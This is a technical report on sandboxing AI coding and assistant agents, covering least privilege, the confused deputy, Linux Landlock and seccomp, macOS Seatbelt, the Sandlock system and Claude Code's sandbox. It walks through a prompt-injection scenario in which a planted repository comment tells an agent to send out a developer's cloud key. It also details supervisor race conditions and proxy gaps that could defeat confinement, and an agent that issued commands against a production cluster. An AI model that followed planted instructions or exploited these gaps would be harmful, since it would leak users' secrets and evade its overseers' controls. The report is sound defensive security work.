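# Confining AI agents: sandboxes, least-privilege permissions and the nono project

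## Why coding and assistant agents need confinement

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and calls tools, such as a shell or a web browser, to carry out a task. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files, run tests and submit changes to software projects. Assistant agents such as the open-source OpenClaw also read email, manage calendars and act on the user's online accounts. Many agents run on the user's machine under the user's account, and can access whatever that account can access unless something prevents it. Confining an agent means limiting which files it can read or change, which network addresses it can contact and which keys it holds. This is usually done with a sandbox, an environment that enforces such limits on a program.

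Half a century ago, time-sharing computers already had to run programs that nobody fully trusted, and most of the vocabulary of confinement comes from those systems. An AI agent complicates the problem because it decides what to do next by reading text, some of it written by strangers.

### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In the paper's account, the loop starts when the agent runtime, the software around the model, gathers the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and anything the agent has stored about the user. The runtime sends these to the model as a list of messages, and the model returns text. If the text contains a tool call (the name of a tool plus its arguments, such as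 a shell command), the runtime runs the tool, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps. In the paper's example, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet, and the agent fetches the data for the user's location, writes it to a file and reports back.

The model only produces text. The runtime turns that text into action, such as changing a file, which makes it an obvious place for a check. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user and the runtime to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which every program has to go through to reach files and devices. The comparison also shows a weakness, because the user's request, a web page and the error message from a failed test all end up in the same list of messages. All four OpenClaw-style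 agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted material in this way.

The shell is the most important of an agent's tools because a shell command can start any other program on the machine. On Unix-like systems a program runs with the permissions of the person who started it, and so does every program that it starts. The developer starts the runtime, the runtime starts a shell, the shell starts the test suite, and the test suite loads a few hundred libraries, all with the developer's full permissions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes coding agents as running command-line tools "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user". Those permissions typically give access to login keys for other machines, cloud credentials and the source code of unrelated projects. By default the operating system does not distinguish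 between commands the model wrote and commands the developer typed.

Pirch and colleagues exclude coding agents from their study because, they say, these agents run in a more tightly controlled environment. That is fair for an agent hosted on the vendor's machines, but NVIDIA's description is the accurate one for an agent running on a laptop with no sandbox.

Many runtimes inspect each command or ask the user to approve it, but NVIDIA gives a reason to distrust each method. People who face a steady stream of approval requests begin to approve them without reading. Inspection covers only the commands that the runtime launches itself, not the programs those commands start, so a harmless-looking instruction to run the tests will run whatever code the tests contain. Runtimes also have bugs of their own. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release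 in November 2025, five of them critical.

Written rules for the model are weaker still. A standing instruction not to read credentials works only as long as the model follows it, and text that arrives later can override it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that a check that refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% that attackers can search for systematically. This is the main argument for enforcing limits in the operating system, with kernel features such as Landlock and seccomp on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS, which cover every program in the sandbox regardless of how it started.

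### Three sources of harm

Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material the agent reads, has had most of the attention. NVIDIA lists several places where these instructions can hide, including repositories, pull requests, project histories, the instruction files that coding agents load when they start, and responses from outside tool servers. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why nobody can simply stop agents from acting on what they read. An agent asked to summarise one issue in a bug tracker may find that it depends on another and sensibly decide to summarise both. Tool documentation also has to change an agent's behaviour, since the agent learns from it how to use the tool. A useful instruction differs from a malicious one in where it came from and how far it shifts the task, and current agents have poor information about where text came from.

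Models can also make damaging mistakes without an attacker, such as putting the wrong path in a delete command. Eficode's *Don't let AI Coding Agents inherit your trust* gives a first-hand account of a near miss. The author had asked a coding agent to work out how some operations scripts might fit Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and then noticed it issuing commands against a production cluster. The agent was functioning normally and gathering context for the task, but the session had given it the author's own access to the cluster. Nothing broke or leaked, though the agent could have accessed the cluster's secrets throughout. OpenClaw's own documentation, as quoted in Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, recommends its optional containers for "when the model does something dumb". NVIDIA's guidance explicitly treats inaccurate output as the user's responsibility,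 which seems too narrow, since limiting what an agent can write contains mistakes as well as attacks.

A malicious package can do harm even when the model is neither deceived nor careless. Coding agents routinely install third-party libraries, and a library can contain a program that steals files. Assistant agents are also exposed through "skills", which are written descriptions of how to achieve a goal and can include programs. Pirch and colleagues report that skill marketplaces offer over a million skills, and that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions does nothing to stop a bundled program once it is running.

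The three look much the same at the operating system level, because in each case a process running as the user opens a file or a connection that the task did not call for. A limit on the process therefore works even if nobody has diagnosed the cause. Christodorescu and colleagues collected 11 attacks on agent products, including one in which the coding agent Devin leaked secrets. They class it as a failure on two counts, because the agent had more privilege than its task needed and nothing controlled where sensitive information could flow.

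Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a shared project. The agent has to read and edit the project's files, run the tests, contact the company that serves the model, and send the change to the code-hosting site using a token for the developer's account. An attacker has planted an instruction in the repository, perhaps in a comment beside the failing test, to find the developer's cloud key and send it to an outside address. The agent doesn't need cloud access to fix the test, but the key is in a file in the developer's home directory, where the cloud provider's software put it months ago.

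### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

An agent can read a key file that nobody gave it because it runs under the developer's account. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this kind of permission ambient authority, which they define as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Their example is the Unix function that opens a file. A program supplies a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under. They liken this to a building without keys, where doors open for anyone judged worthy.

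The opposing rule is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), state it as the requirement that every program and every user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommend it chiefly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the wayward delete command was in view from the start. Two of their other principles matter as much for sandboxes:

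- Complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority. This includes accesses during start-up and recovery, and it makes any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check suspect.
- Fail-safe defaults: access should depend on explicit permission, with refusal as the default. If someone forgets an entry in a list of permitted things, a legitimate action fails and somebody soon notices. If someone forgets an entry in a list of forbidden things, the gap can stay open for years.

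An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations or actions, and anything not on it is refused. A mechanism fails closed if it refuses actions that no rule covers, and fails open if it allows them.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare its permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that must comment on issue 745 in a bug tracker. It should be able only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. The only basis for choosing them is a request in ordinary English and a context that by now contains untrusted text. A sandbox configured once for a whole project can only approximate these changing permissions.

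A program can misuse its permissions even when it has a good reason for each of them. Norm Hardy learned this at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. His 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler there that let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

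Hardy argues that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the new permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both the user and the operators, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. A check for the directory's name would have blocked people who were entitled to write there. The company added a way to switch between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

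In the pull-request example, the agent is the deputy. The attacker has no access to the developer's cloud account, but the agent does, and a few lines of text are enough to make the agent use that access for the attacker. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates". Agents are arguably also worse placed than Hardy's compiler to avoid this confusion. The compiler's code kept the statistics file and the user's file separate, and only lacked a way to communicate that distinction to the operating system. A model receives all its input in one stream and would have to work out for itself whose instruction it is carrying out.

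### What "capability" means, and what nono means by it

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which in the strict sense is an unforgeable reference to a resource that also grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. Each would both identify a file and authorise writing to it. A user with no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output there by typing its name. The compiler could no longer mix up its two authorities, because it would have to choose one each time it wrote. Miller and colleagues add that a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, so a designer can work out in advance who could ever obtain it. The Unix file descriptor, the handle a program gets when it opens a file, is similar to a capability.

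nono, an open-source runtime for confining agents, uses the word more loosely. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), it comes from nolabs, a company that Luke Hinds co-founded after building the software-signing project Sigstore. In nono's library documentation a "CapabilitySet" is a list of paths, each with a mode of access, together with network settings. The sample set gives read access to the system directories, read and write access to one project directory, and no network. Once the library has applied the set, the process cannot undo it, and every program that it starts inherits the same limits.

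That applies least privilege, but the process still refers to files by name, and the kernel still decides whether it may open them. By Miller and colleagues' test, the authority inside the list remains ambient, because the process can open far fewer files but still does so without presenting a capability. Sophos's term, "capability allow-lists", is more accurate.

HackerNoon's *The kernel is where sovereignty lives*, which argues for nono, presents it as a structural solution to the confused deputy problem. That holds for files off the list, since no planted instruction can make use of a file that the process cannot open. But the agent is just as easy to trick into misusing anything on the list. If the developer had granted access to the cloud key because last week's task needed it, the attacker's comment would work.

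### Two directions of protection

A sandbox can protect the host from the agent, and it can stop data from leaving over the network. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish unauthorised modification of information from unauthorised release. They use "confinement" only for the control of release, meaning that a borrowed program may use data but cannot pass it on. The term now covers both kinds of protection.

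NVIDIA's list of mandatory controls has the same division. Blocking connections to arbitrary addresses prevents an attacker from stealing data or controlling the machine remotely. Blocking writes outside the project directory protects the host, especially the start-up files that run the next time the user opens a terminal. NVIDIA also requires blocking changes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are, because commands in those files often run outside the sandbox. Blocking reads outside the project is only "recommended", which makes sense if the network controls work but looks risky if they fail.

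A sandbox can protect against damage without protecting against leaks, or the reverse. A virtual machine with an open network connection keeps the agent away from the laptop's disk, but does not protect a key that the user copied into the machine for the agent to use. An agent with no network access but full write access to the home directory cannot send anything out, but it can delete everything in that directory. It could also alter a start-up file that later runs outside the sandbox with network access, which would remove the protection against leaks too.

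For the developer with the failing test, either hiding the home directory or blocking the connection to the attacker's address would defeat the planted instruction as written. Neither is enough in general. The agent must be able to open a pull request, which anyone can read on a public project, so it can leak any key it holds through a destination that every workable allowlist has to include. This is a reason to keep real keys away from the agent altogether, as NVIDIA also recommends. Hiding the home directory only partly does this, because developers often leave secrets in settings files inside the project directory, which the agent must be able to read.

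## How Linux and macOS confine a process without administrator rights

To hide the home directory from an agent, a developer needs a limit that the kernel enforces and that can be set up from an ordinary account. Unix traditionally required root access to create a separate account for a program or to change which parts of the disk it could see, and many people don't have root access on a work laptop. Using root is also an odd way to reduce risk, because the tool that builds the sandbox then runs with more privileges than the agent inside it.

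Linux and macOS now let a process give up permissions it already has. The kernel can allow this without administrator rights because the process can only lose access. On Linux, the main features are Landlock, which restricts access to files and network ports, and seccomp, which restricts the requests a process can make to the kernel. macOS has Seatbelt. nono uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.

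### Landlock

Mickaël Salaün maintains Landlock and wrote its documentation. The procedure in Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, runs as follows:

1. The process creates an empty ruleset and declares which kinds of action it will cover, such as reading files, writing files or connecting to TCP ports. Landlock will refuse every action of those kinds unless a rule allows it. Kinds that the ruleset does not mention stay unrestricted.
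2. The process adds rules. A file rule names a directory and the actions allowed on everything beneath it. A network rule names a port.
3. The process gives up the ability to gain privileges. Some installed programs run with the administrator's permissions no matter who starts them, and this step stops the process from using them to get more power.
4. The process applies the ruleset to itself. It can add further restrictions later but can never remove any, and every program it starts inherits them.

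An agent launcher does this just before it starts the agent. For the developer with the failing test, the rules might let the agent read and run programs in the system directories, read and write files in the project, and connect to port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic. No rule grants access to the home directory, so neither the agent nor any program it starts can read the cloud key.

Landlock's restrictions apply on top of the normal file permissions, so a rule cannot give a process access that the user's account lacks. A confined process cannot attach to a program outside the sandbox as a debugger, which would let it use that program's access. It cannot mount file systems either, so tools that need to mount them will fail.

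Salaün also explains why a container is not an obvious substitute. Containers use namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of the file system, the network or the list of running programs. Namespaces were designed for separation and offer no fine-grained access rules. They are also complex enough to create security problems, especially when untrusted programs can manipulate them.

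What a ruleset restricts depends on when it is applied. The kernel checks permission to read or write when a process opens a file, not at each later read or write. A file that the launcher opened before applying the ruleset therefore stays usable, so a well-designed launcher closes everything the agent doesn't need. Threads, the parallel strands of work inside one process, caused a similar problem. Until recently, a ruleset bound only the thread that applied it and whatever that thread started later, so a runtime that confined itself after starting several threads left the other threads unrestricted.

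Landlock's network rules can specify ports but not hosts, so an agent allowed to use port 443 to reach the code-hosting site can also use it to reach an attacker's server. Landlock can block most network access, but a coding agent needs an allowlist of destinations, which something outside Landlock has to enforce.

Landlock has also gained features gradually, so the protection it gives depends on the kernel version. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock updates for v6.7* (2023), a request to merge Konstantin Meskhidze's work into the kernel, added control over TCP ports. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1* (2026) solved the problem with threads, and *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* (2026) added control over UDP, the simpler network protocol that carries most name lookups.

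| Linux release | What Landlock gained | What older kernels leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 5.13 | Reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files | Everything, since Landlock is absent |
| 6.7 | TCP, by port | All TCP traffic |
| 6.12 | Abstract Unix sockets, and signals to processes outside the sandbox | Contact with outside processes by either route |
| 7.0 | One ruleset for all threads of a process | Threads already running |
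| 7.1 | Path-based Unix sockets | Services that listen on such sockets |
| 7.2 | UDP, by port | All UDP traffic |
| 7.3 | Tracing of Landlock's decisions, and a flag for more consistent enforcement across a process | No additional kind of file or network access |

Other releases filled smaller gaps. The first two versions of Landlock's interface could not forbid truncating a file (cutting it short), so a process could empty a file that its Landlock rules barred it from writing to. Other versions added control over moving files between directories and sending commands to devices.

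Linux 7.3, the newest kernel, was released on 18 October 2026, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Its changes to Landlock, listed in Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026), mostly help administrators see what Landlock refused and why. Linux 7.1 made more difference to agent sandboxes, because of Unix sockets.

A Unix socket is a channel between programs on the same machine. A path-based socket appears as an entry in a directory, while an abstract socket has only a name that the kernel keeps. The program at the other end may be outside the sandbox and have far more access than the AI agent. For instance, many developers run an SSH agent, which keeps their login keys in memory and signs login requests for programs that connect to its socket. A planted instruction could have led the AI agent to connect to the SSH agent and use it as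 another confused deputy. Leaving the socket's directory off the list of allowed paths did not prevent this, because Landlock's file rules did not cover connections to path-based sockets until Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) added an access right for them.

The new right restricts only connections that leave the sandbox, according to the design discussion in *[PATCH v7 00/11] landlock*, so a test suite can still start a database and connect to it over a socket. Because the new right is a file right, a rule can also permit connections to sockets beneath a chosen directory. Landlock's control over abstract sockets is cruder, because once a sandbox blocks connections to abstract sockets outside it, no rule can make an exception.

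Salaün recommends that programs handle these differences by checking which restrictions the kernel supports and dropping the rest. This makes sense for an ordinary application that uses Landlock as extra protection against its own bugs, where partial protection is better than none and a kernel update should not break anything. It is a poor default for an agent, because the same profile would block all but a few TCP ports on one laptop and none on another with an older kernel, and the user might never notice. In this report's terms, this approach fails open. A sandbox that people rely on should at least warn them or refuse to start when a restriction is unavailable.

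### When rules can only allow

A Landlock file rule can grant access but cannot remove it. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks the directories above it, and one rule that grants the access is enough, so a grant on a directory applies to everything inside it. Suess (2025), in *[PATCH v3 0/5] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, gives the example of a sandbox that should allow writing in the home directory but protect the login keys and shell start-up file inside it, which Landlock cannot currently express.

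The same difficulty comes up within a single project. The agent's own configuration files, which NVIDIA wants sandboxes to protect, are often in the project directory, and the agent has to write to the rest of it. With Landlock, the only way to protect those files is to grant access to each of the other files and folders separately, which is close to Salaün's advice to place rules as far down the directory tree as possible. But a list made when the agent starts won't include folders that the agent creates later.

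Applying a second ruleset on top of the first doesn't help exclude a single folder either. Landlock allows up to 16 layers, and a process needs permission from all of them, so a second layer can narrow the first. But the second layer is also a list of permitted directories, so excluding one folder still requires listing all the others.

Suess's proposed flag would stop a directory from inheriting permissions granted to the directories above it. Suess's *[PATCH v9 2/9] landlock* is the ninth version of the proposal, but the flag is not among the changes Salaün submitted for Linux 7.3. It could appear in 7.4 at the earliest, which may come out before the end of December 2026, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Released With Faster I/O Performance*. Either way, developers will be running older kernels for years.

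### seccomp and the check-to-use race

Landlock has no rules for most of the several hundred system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel to open files, start processes, create network connections and so on. With seccomp, a process installs a small filter that the kernel runs at every system call. The filter can allow the call or make it fail, and any programs the process starts later inherit it. Seccomp works well for blocking calls that no program in the sandbox should need.

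A seccomp filter receives the number of the system call and the raw values of its arguments. It can check an argument that is a plain number, such as the type of network connection. But a program passes a file name to the kernel as a pointer, which is the address in the program's memory where the name begins. The filter runs in a restricted environment inside the kernel and cannot follow the pointer, so it can block a program from opening any files at all but not from opening one particular file.

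Linux 5.0 introduced user notification, a way to pass such decisions to another program. The Linux manual page, reproduced in CS50's *seccomp_unotify*, describes how it works. The confined process installs a filter and gives a channel for receiving notifications to the supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox. When the confined process makes a call the filter has marked, the kernel pauses the process before carrying out the call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor can read the paused process's memory to follow the pointer. It then replies with either a result for the kernel to return or an instruction to carry out the original call.

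The manual illustrates this with a program that tries to create directories. If the requested path is in the temporary directory, the supervisor creates the directory itself and reports success. If the path is relative to the current directory, the supervisor lets the original call continue. It refuses any other path.

Letting the original call continue would be unsafe as a security check, because the kernel reads the path again from the confined process's memory after the supervisor has approved it. Only the thread that made the call is paused, so another thread sharing that memory can change the path between the two reads. A faster supervisor shortens the time available for this check-to-use race but does not eliminate it.

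According to the manual, user notification therefore "can not be used to implement a security policy". It is meant to let a more privileged program do things for a less privileged one, such as mounting a disk for a container that isn't allowed to mount one. A supervisor should let a call continue only when another mechanism would block it if its arguments turned out to be dangerous. In a sandbox, Landlock can be that mechanism for file paths, because it bases its decision on the file that the kernel actually opens.

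Races can also occur when the supervisor reads memory. The paused process might die and the kernel might give its process ID to a new process, so the supervisor would read the wrong program's memory. Or a signal might interrupt the call, and the confined program might then continue and reuse the memory that held the path. According to the manual, supervisors should check that the notification is still valid after reading the memory and before using what they read, and a filter must prevent the confined process from installing another filter that takes precedence over notification.

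A sandbox can avoid the main race if the supervisor does the operation itself. The supervisor copies the arguments once, then checks and uses that copy. For a request to open a file, it opens the file and places the resulting file descriptor in the confined process, which Linux has supported since version 5.9. The kernel never carries out the original call, so changing the path after the copy is made has no effect. The agent gets a handle to one file chosen by the supervisor, much like a capability in the strict sense.

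The agent's Landlock rules do not bind a supervisor outside the sandbox, so when the supervisor opens a file for the agent, it uses its own, wider permissions. This makes it a deputy like the compiler in Hardy's paper. If it misinterprets a path or an address, it can give the agent access that the kernel would have refused. Limiting what the supervisor does leaves fewer places for such a mistake.

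### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS does without this division of labour for most purposes, because Seatbelt's rules are more expressive than Landlock's. A Seatbelt profile is a text file in a small language based on Scheme, a programming language. It sets a default, which should be refusal, and then lists rules. Each rule allows or denies a type of operation, such as reading files or making outgoing connections, and can limit itself to particular paths or patterns. The kernel applies the profile to a process as it starts, and the process's children inherit it.

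Deny rules can handle the earlier example. A profile can allow writing throughout a project and then deny writing to the agent's configuration files, because a later rule normally takes precedence over an earlier one. But deny rules have the problem that Saltzer and Schroeder identified with lists of forbidden things, since the agent can read any key in a place that the profile's author forgot to deny. They are safest as small exceptions to a grant that is already narrow.

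They also make profiles hard to move between systems. A rule that protects a subfolder of an allowed folder works on a Mac but has no direct equivalent in Landlock. On Linux, a tool that supports both systems has to reject the rule, enforce it some other way or ignore it, and ignoring it would leave the user with less protection than the profile specifies.

Apple's manual page marks `sandbox-exec`, the command that runs a program under a custom Seatbelt profile, as deprecated and directs developers to App Sandbox instead. App Sandbox uses the same kernel mechanism, but an application declares its permissions in advance as part of its signed code, which does not suit a command-line agent that needs different folders for every project. Apple also does not publish a full specification of the profile language for outside developers. Seatbelt seems unlikely to disappear, since macOS uses it to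 confine its own services, but Apple has not promised to keep custom profiles working for the agent sandboxes that depend on them.

### Sandlock: fixed rules in the kernel, other decisions in a supervisor

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the Linux features into a sandbox for commands that agents run. It is open source, has about 7,000 lines of Rust and needs no administrator rights. Sandlock makes each decision at the earliest point where it can do so soundly. If the answer is known before the program starts, as with a list of readable directories, Sandlock gives the rule to Landlock or a seccomp filter. If the answer depends on what the program does, as with the address it tries to contact, Sandlock sends the system call to a supervisor, and it refuses if neither method can decide without a race condition.

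When an agent issues a command, Sandlock creates a child process and holds it until the supervisor is ready, so that no untrusted code runs unsupervised. Landlock rules and a seccomp filter are applied to the child before it starts the command. Sandlock will not run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, the release in which Landlock gained control over abstract sockets and signals. This is the opposite of the best-effort approach in Landlock's documentation, and it seems the better choice for this purpose.

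Landlock and the supervisor divide the enforcement of network rules. If a policy names only TCP ports, Landlock alone enforces it. If the policy names hosts, the supervisor looks up their addresses once, when the sandbox starts, and allows only those addresses, so an attacker gains nothing by later changing where a permitted name points. A policy cannot use wildcards such as "any address under this domain", because the supervisor needs a definite address to check. When the program tries to connect, the supervisor takes its own copy of the destination, checks it and makes the connection on the program's behalf.

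Allowing an address can still permit too much, because several services may share it. Sandlock can therefore send web traffic through a local proxy that checks the method, host and path of each request. The proxy can check encrypted requests only if the confined program trusts a certificate that Sandlock supplies. Otherwise, Sandlock checks only the address.

Sandlock's handling of connections respects the manual's warning, because the kernel never carries out the confined program's own call. File paths stay with Landlock, which doesn't have the race the manual warns about. Starting a program is harder, because the kernel has to carry out the original call. The application using Sandlock can supply a function that inspects each command's arguments and can tighten the rules before that happens. To keep the arguments from changing in between, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process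 that could share the memory holding them. If the system does not permit freezing, Sandlock refuses to start the program.

Wang and Zheng use this function to detect when a task enters a new phase. For example, installing packages needs the network, but running the tests afterwards usually does not. When the function detects that the test runner has started, it can withdraw network access for the rest of the run, and the lower layers enforce the change. Wang and Zheng do not treat the function itself as a barrier, because it checks names, and a hostile program can evade that check by renaming a forbidden tool or writing its own version.

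Sandlock can also hold back changes to files. A command writes to a separate layer instead of the project itself, and its later reads include those changes. The agent or the user can then apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. The misdirected delete command therefore does no lasting damage if someone checks the result before applying it. This does not help with data already sent over the network, a problem Wang and Zheng leave to future work.

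#### Stages with different permissions

A single sandbox does not work well for tasks that need private data, untrusted material and network access at once. Sandlock lets a developer split such a task into stages connected by pipes, each with its own rules. In the paper's example, one stage can read a directory of private data and passes a file to a second stage, which converts the text to capitals. The second stage cannot access the directory, so an attacker who took control of that stage would see nothing from the directory except the text that came through the pipe.

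Applied to an agent, the stage that reads untrusted web pages could run without network access, and the stage with network access could run without private files. CaMeL, a research system for controlling what an agent does with data, assumes that something else will enforce this kind of separation. Wang and Zheng caution that the rules limit what a stage can reach but not what it writes into the pipe, so a compromised stage can still feed misleading text to the next one. They add that whoever writes the pipeline has to find a workable way to divide it, which is the harder problem in practice. In the pull-request example, the stage that publishes the fix needs both network access and the project's files, which may include secrets that somebody left there.

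#### What the measurements cover

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock, their own system, on a modest computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory, running Linux 6.18. They describe the evaluation as preliminary, and their evidence includes no results from an independent team. Wang works for the company whose public code repository hosts Sandlock.

They first ran ten checks of whether the limits held, and all ten came out as the policy required. Sandlock refused reads and writes outside the permitted directories, refused a connection to an unlisted host, kept one stage out of another's private directory, and stopped a process that exceeded its memory limit. These tests show that the features work in normal operation, but nobody tried to get around the rules, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the features would withstand an attacker.

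The start-up test was a command that only prints a line of text. Over 20 runs, it took a median of about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock, roughly 5 more than without it. With Docker, the most widely used container system, it took around a quarter of a second, about 44 times as long as with Sandlock. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and at that rate Docker's delay becomes noticeable.

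The comparison somewhat overstates Sandlock's advantage. It starts a new Docker container for every command, but an agent could keep one container open for a whole session and incur most of the startup delay only once. Firejail and bubblewrap, two lightweight sandbox launchers more similar to Sandlock, are also faster than Docker, at about 30 milliseconds in Wang and Zheng's table of alternatives. Few people waiting for a language model would notice the difference between that and Sandlock's 6 milliseconds.

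The second test used Redis, an in-memory database that handles many small requests quickly, so any delay added to each request is easy to see. Each run sent 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients, and the figures are medians of five runs.

| Measure | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
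| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long |

Sandlock's results differ from those without a sandbox by no more than the normal variation between runs. But the Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, with the traffic staying in the kernel. An agent that may contact only certain hosts needs the supervisor, which adds a measurable delay. In a separate test, a small message and its reply took a median of 20 microseconds without a sandbox, 19 in Docker, and 55 with the supervisor checking each send. Wang and Zheng point out that an extra 35 microseconds hardly matters to an agent that waits between a tenth of a second and ten seconds for a model to answer.

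Performance on file-heavy work is less certain. In its default form, the feature that holds back file changes sends file operations through the supervisor. Compiling a large project involves a great many of these operations, and the published tests do not measure how long that takes. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node.js, the build tool make and the test tool pytest without modifying them, after granting access to the temporary directories these programs use. They leave a wider study of compatibility for later.

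#### Threats that Sandlock excludes

Sandlock's security model assumes that the Linux kernel, Sandlock's own supervisor and the agent runtime that uses it can be trusted. It does not cover kernel flaws, attackers who already have administrator rights, deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources, or side channels, which leak information indirectly through things like timing. To enforce its memory limit, Sandlock adds up the memory a program requests. This catches an ordinary runaway program, but Wang and Zheng say that the kernel's own resource controls are stronger against deliberate abuse.

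Landlock could not yet restrict path-based Unix sockets in Linux 6.18, and the paper describes the supervisor as checking internet addresses when a process tries to connect. A confined command might therefore be able to reach a user's SSH agent, which listens on such a socket. On Linux 7.1 or later, Sandlock could use Landlock to block that connection.

Trusting the runtime is also a substantial assumption, given OpenClaw's record of vulnerabilities. In its usual mode, Sandlock confines the commands the runtime starts but leaves the runtime with the user's full access. A runtime can also apply the Landlock rules to itself, but it then loses the supervisor's checks, because the supervisor has to be a separate parent process. To avoid sharing a kernel between hostile programs from different customers on one machine, Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs, which each have their own kernel.

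## The sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex each include a sandbox for the commands their agents run, built from the host system's kernel features. Anthropic and OpenAI present these sandboxes as a way to protect the user's machine and to make up for permission prompts, an older safeguard that had stopped working as intended.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

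A permission prompt pauses the agent before it executes the model's tool call. The runtime shows the proposed command or edit, and the user refuses it, allows it once, or turns off prompts for commands of that kind. Permission prompts were Claude Code's main defence at first. The agent could read files freely but needed approval to write to a file, run a shell command or use the network, except for a few commands the runtime classified as safe. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company thought this reasonable because most users were developers, who can read a shell command and judge what it will do.

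Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of permission prompts, and the company says they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. An automated reviewer at OpenAI, described below, approves 99% of the requests it receives, even though it examines every one.

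Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users have turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had permanently allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers anything a Python program can do. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes another coding agent, also observe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

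A sandbox lets the user set limits in advance instead of approving actions one by one, and the agent works inside those limits without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the feature for Claude Code that October, reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic gave no matching count of harmful actions that the sandbox stopped.

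### Claude Code's sandbox

On macOS, Claude Code confines commands with Seatbelt. On Linux, and in WSL2 (the Linux environment inside Windows), it uses bubblewrap, which relies on namespaces. Bubblewrap can make one folder read-only inside a writable one, which Landlock's rules cannot express. If a protected file does not exist yet, Claude Code puts an empty read-only placeholder there while the command runs, so the command cannot create the file. An optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets. On native Windows, commands run without a sandbox.

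The user has to turn on Claude Code's sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a package the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands unconfined. A setting makes it refuse to start instead, and administrators can impose that setting on a whole organisation.

Once the sandbox is on, a command can write to the project directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. It can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to block. The list of permitted network hosts starts empty, and in the ordinary manual mode the user gets a prompt the first time a command tries to contact a new host.

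Under these defaults, the planted instruction in the failing-test example could lead the agent to read the cloud key. If the agent then tried to send the key to an unknown address, the developer would see a permission prompt and, if tired, might approve it. The developer can reduce this risk by blocking reads of the home directory outside the project and by setting the sandbox to refuse unlisted hosts without asking. Claude Code can also use a credential proxy to keep some real keys out of the sandbox.

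The network limits apply whether or not a program cooperates. On Linux, a sandboxed command has no connection to the outside network, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks everything except a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy forwards only requests whose host name is on the list of allowed hosts. Some legitimate tools, including most database drivers, fail even when their host is on the list because they try to connect directly. The proxy doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a hostile program may be able to exploit this to reach a host that is not on the list, and that allowing a site as broad as GitHub creates a route for data to leak.

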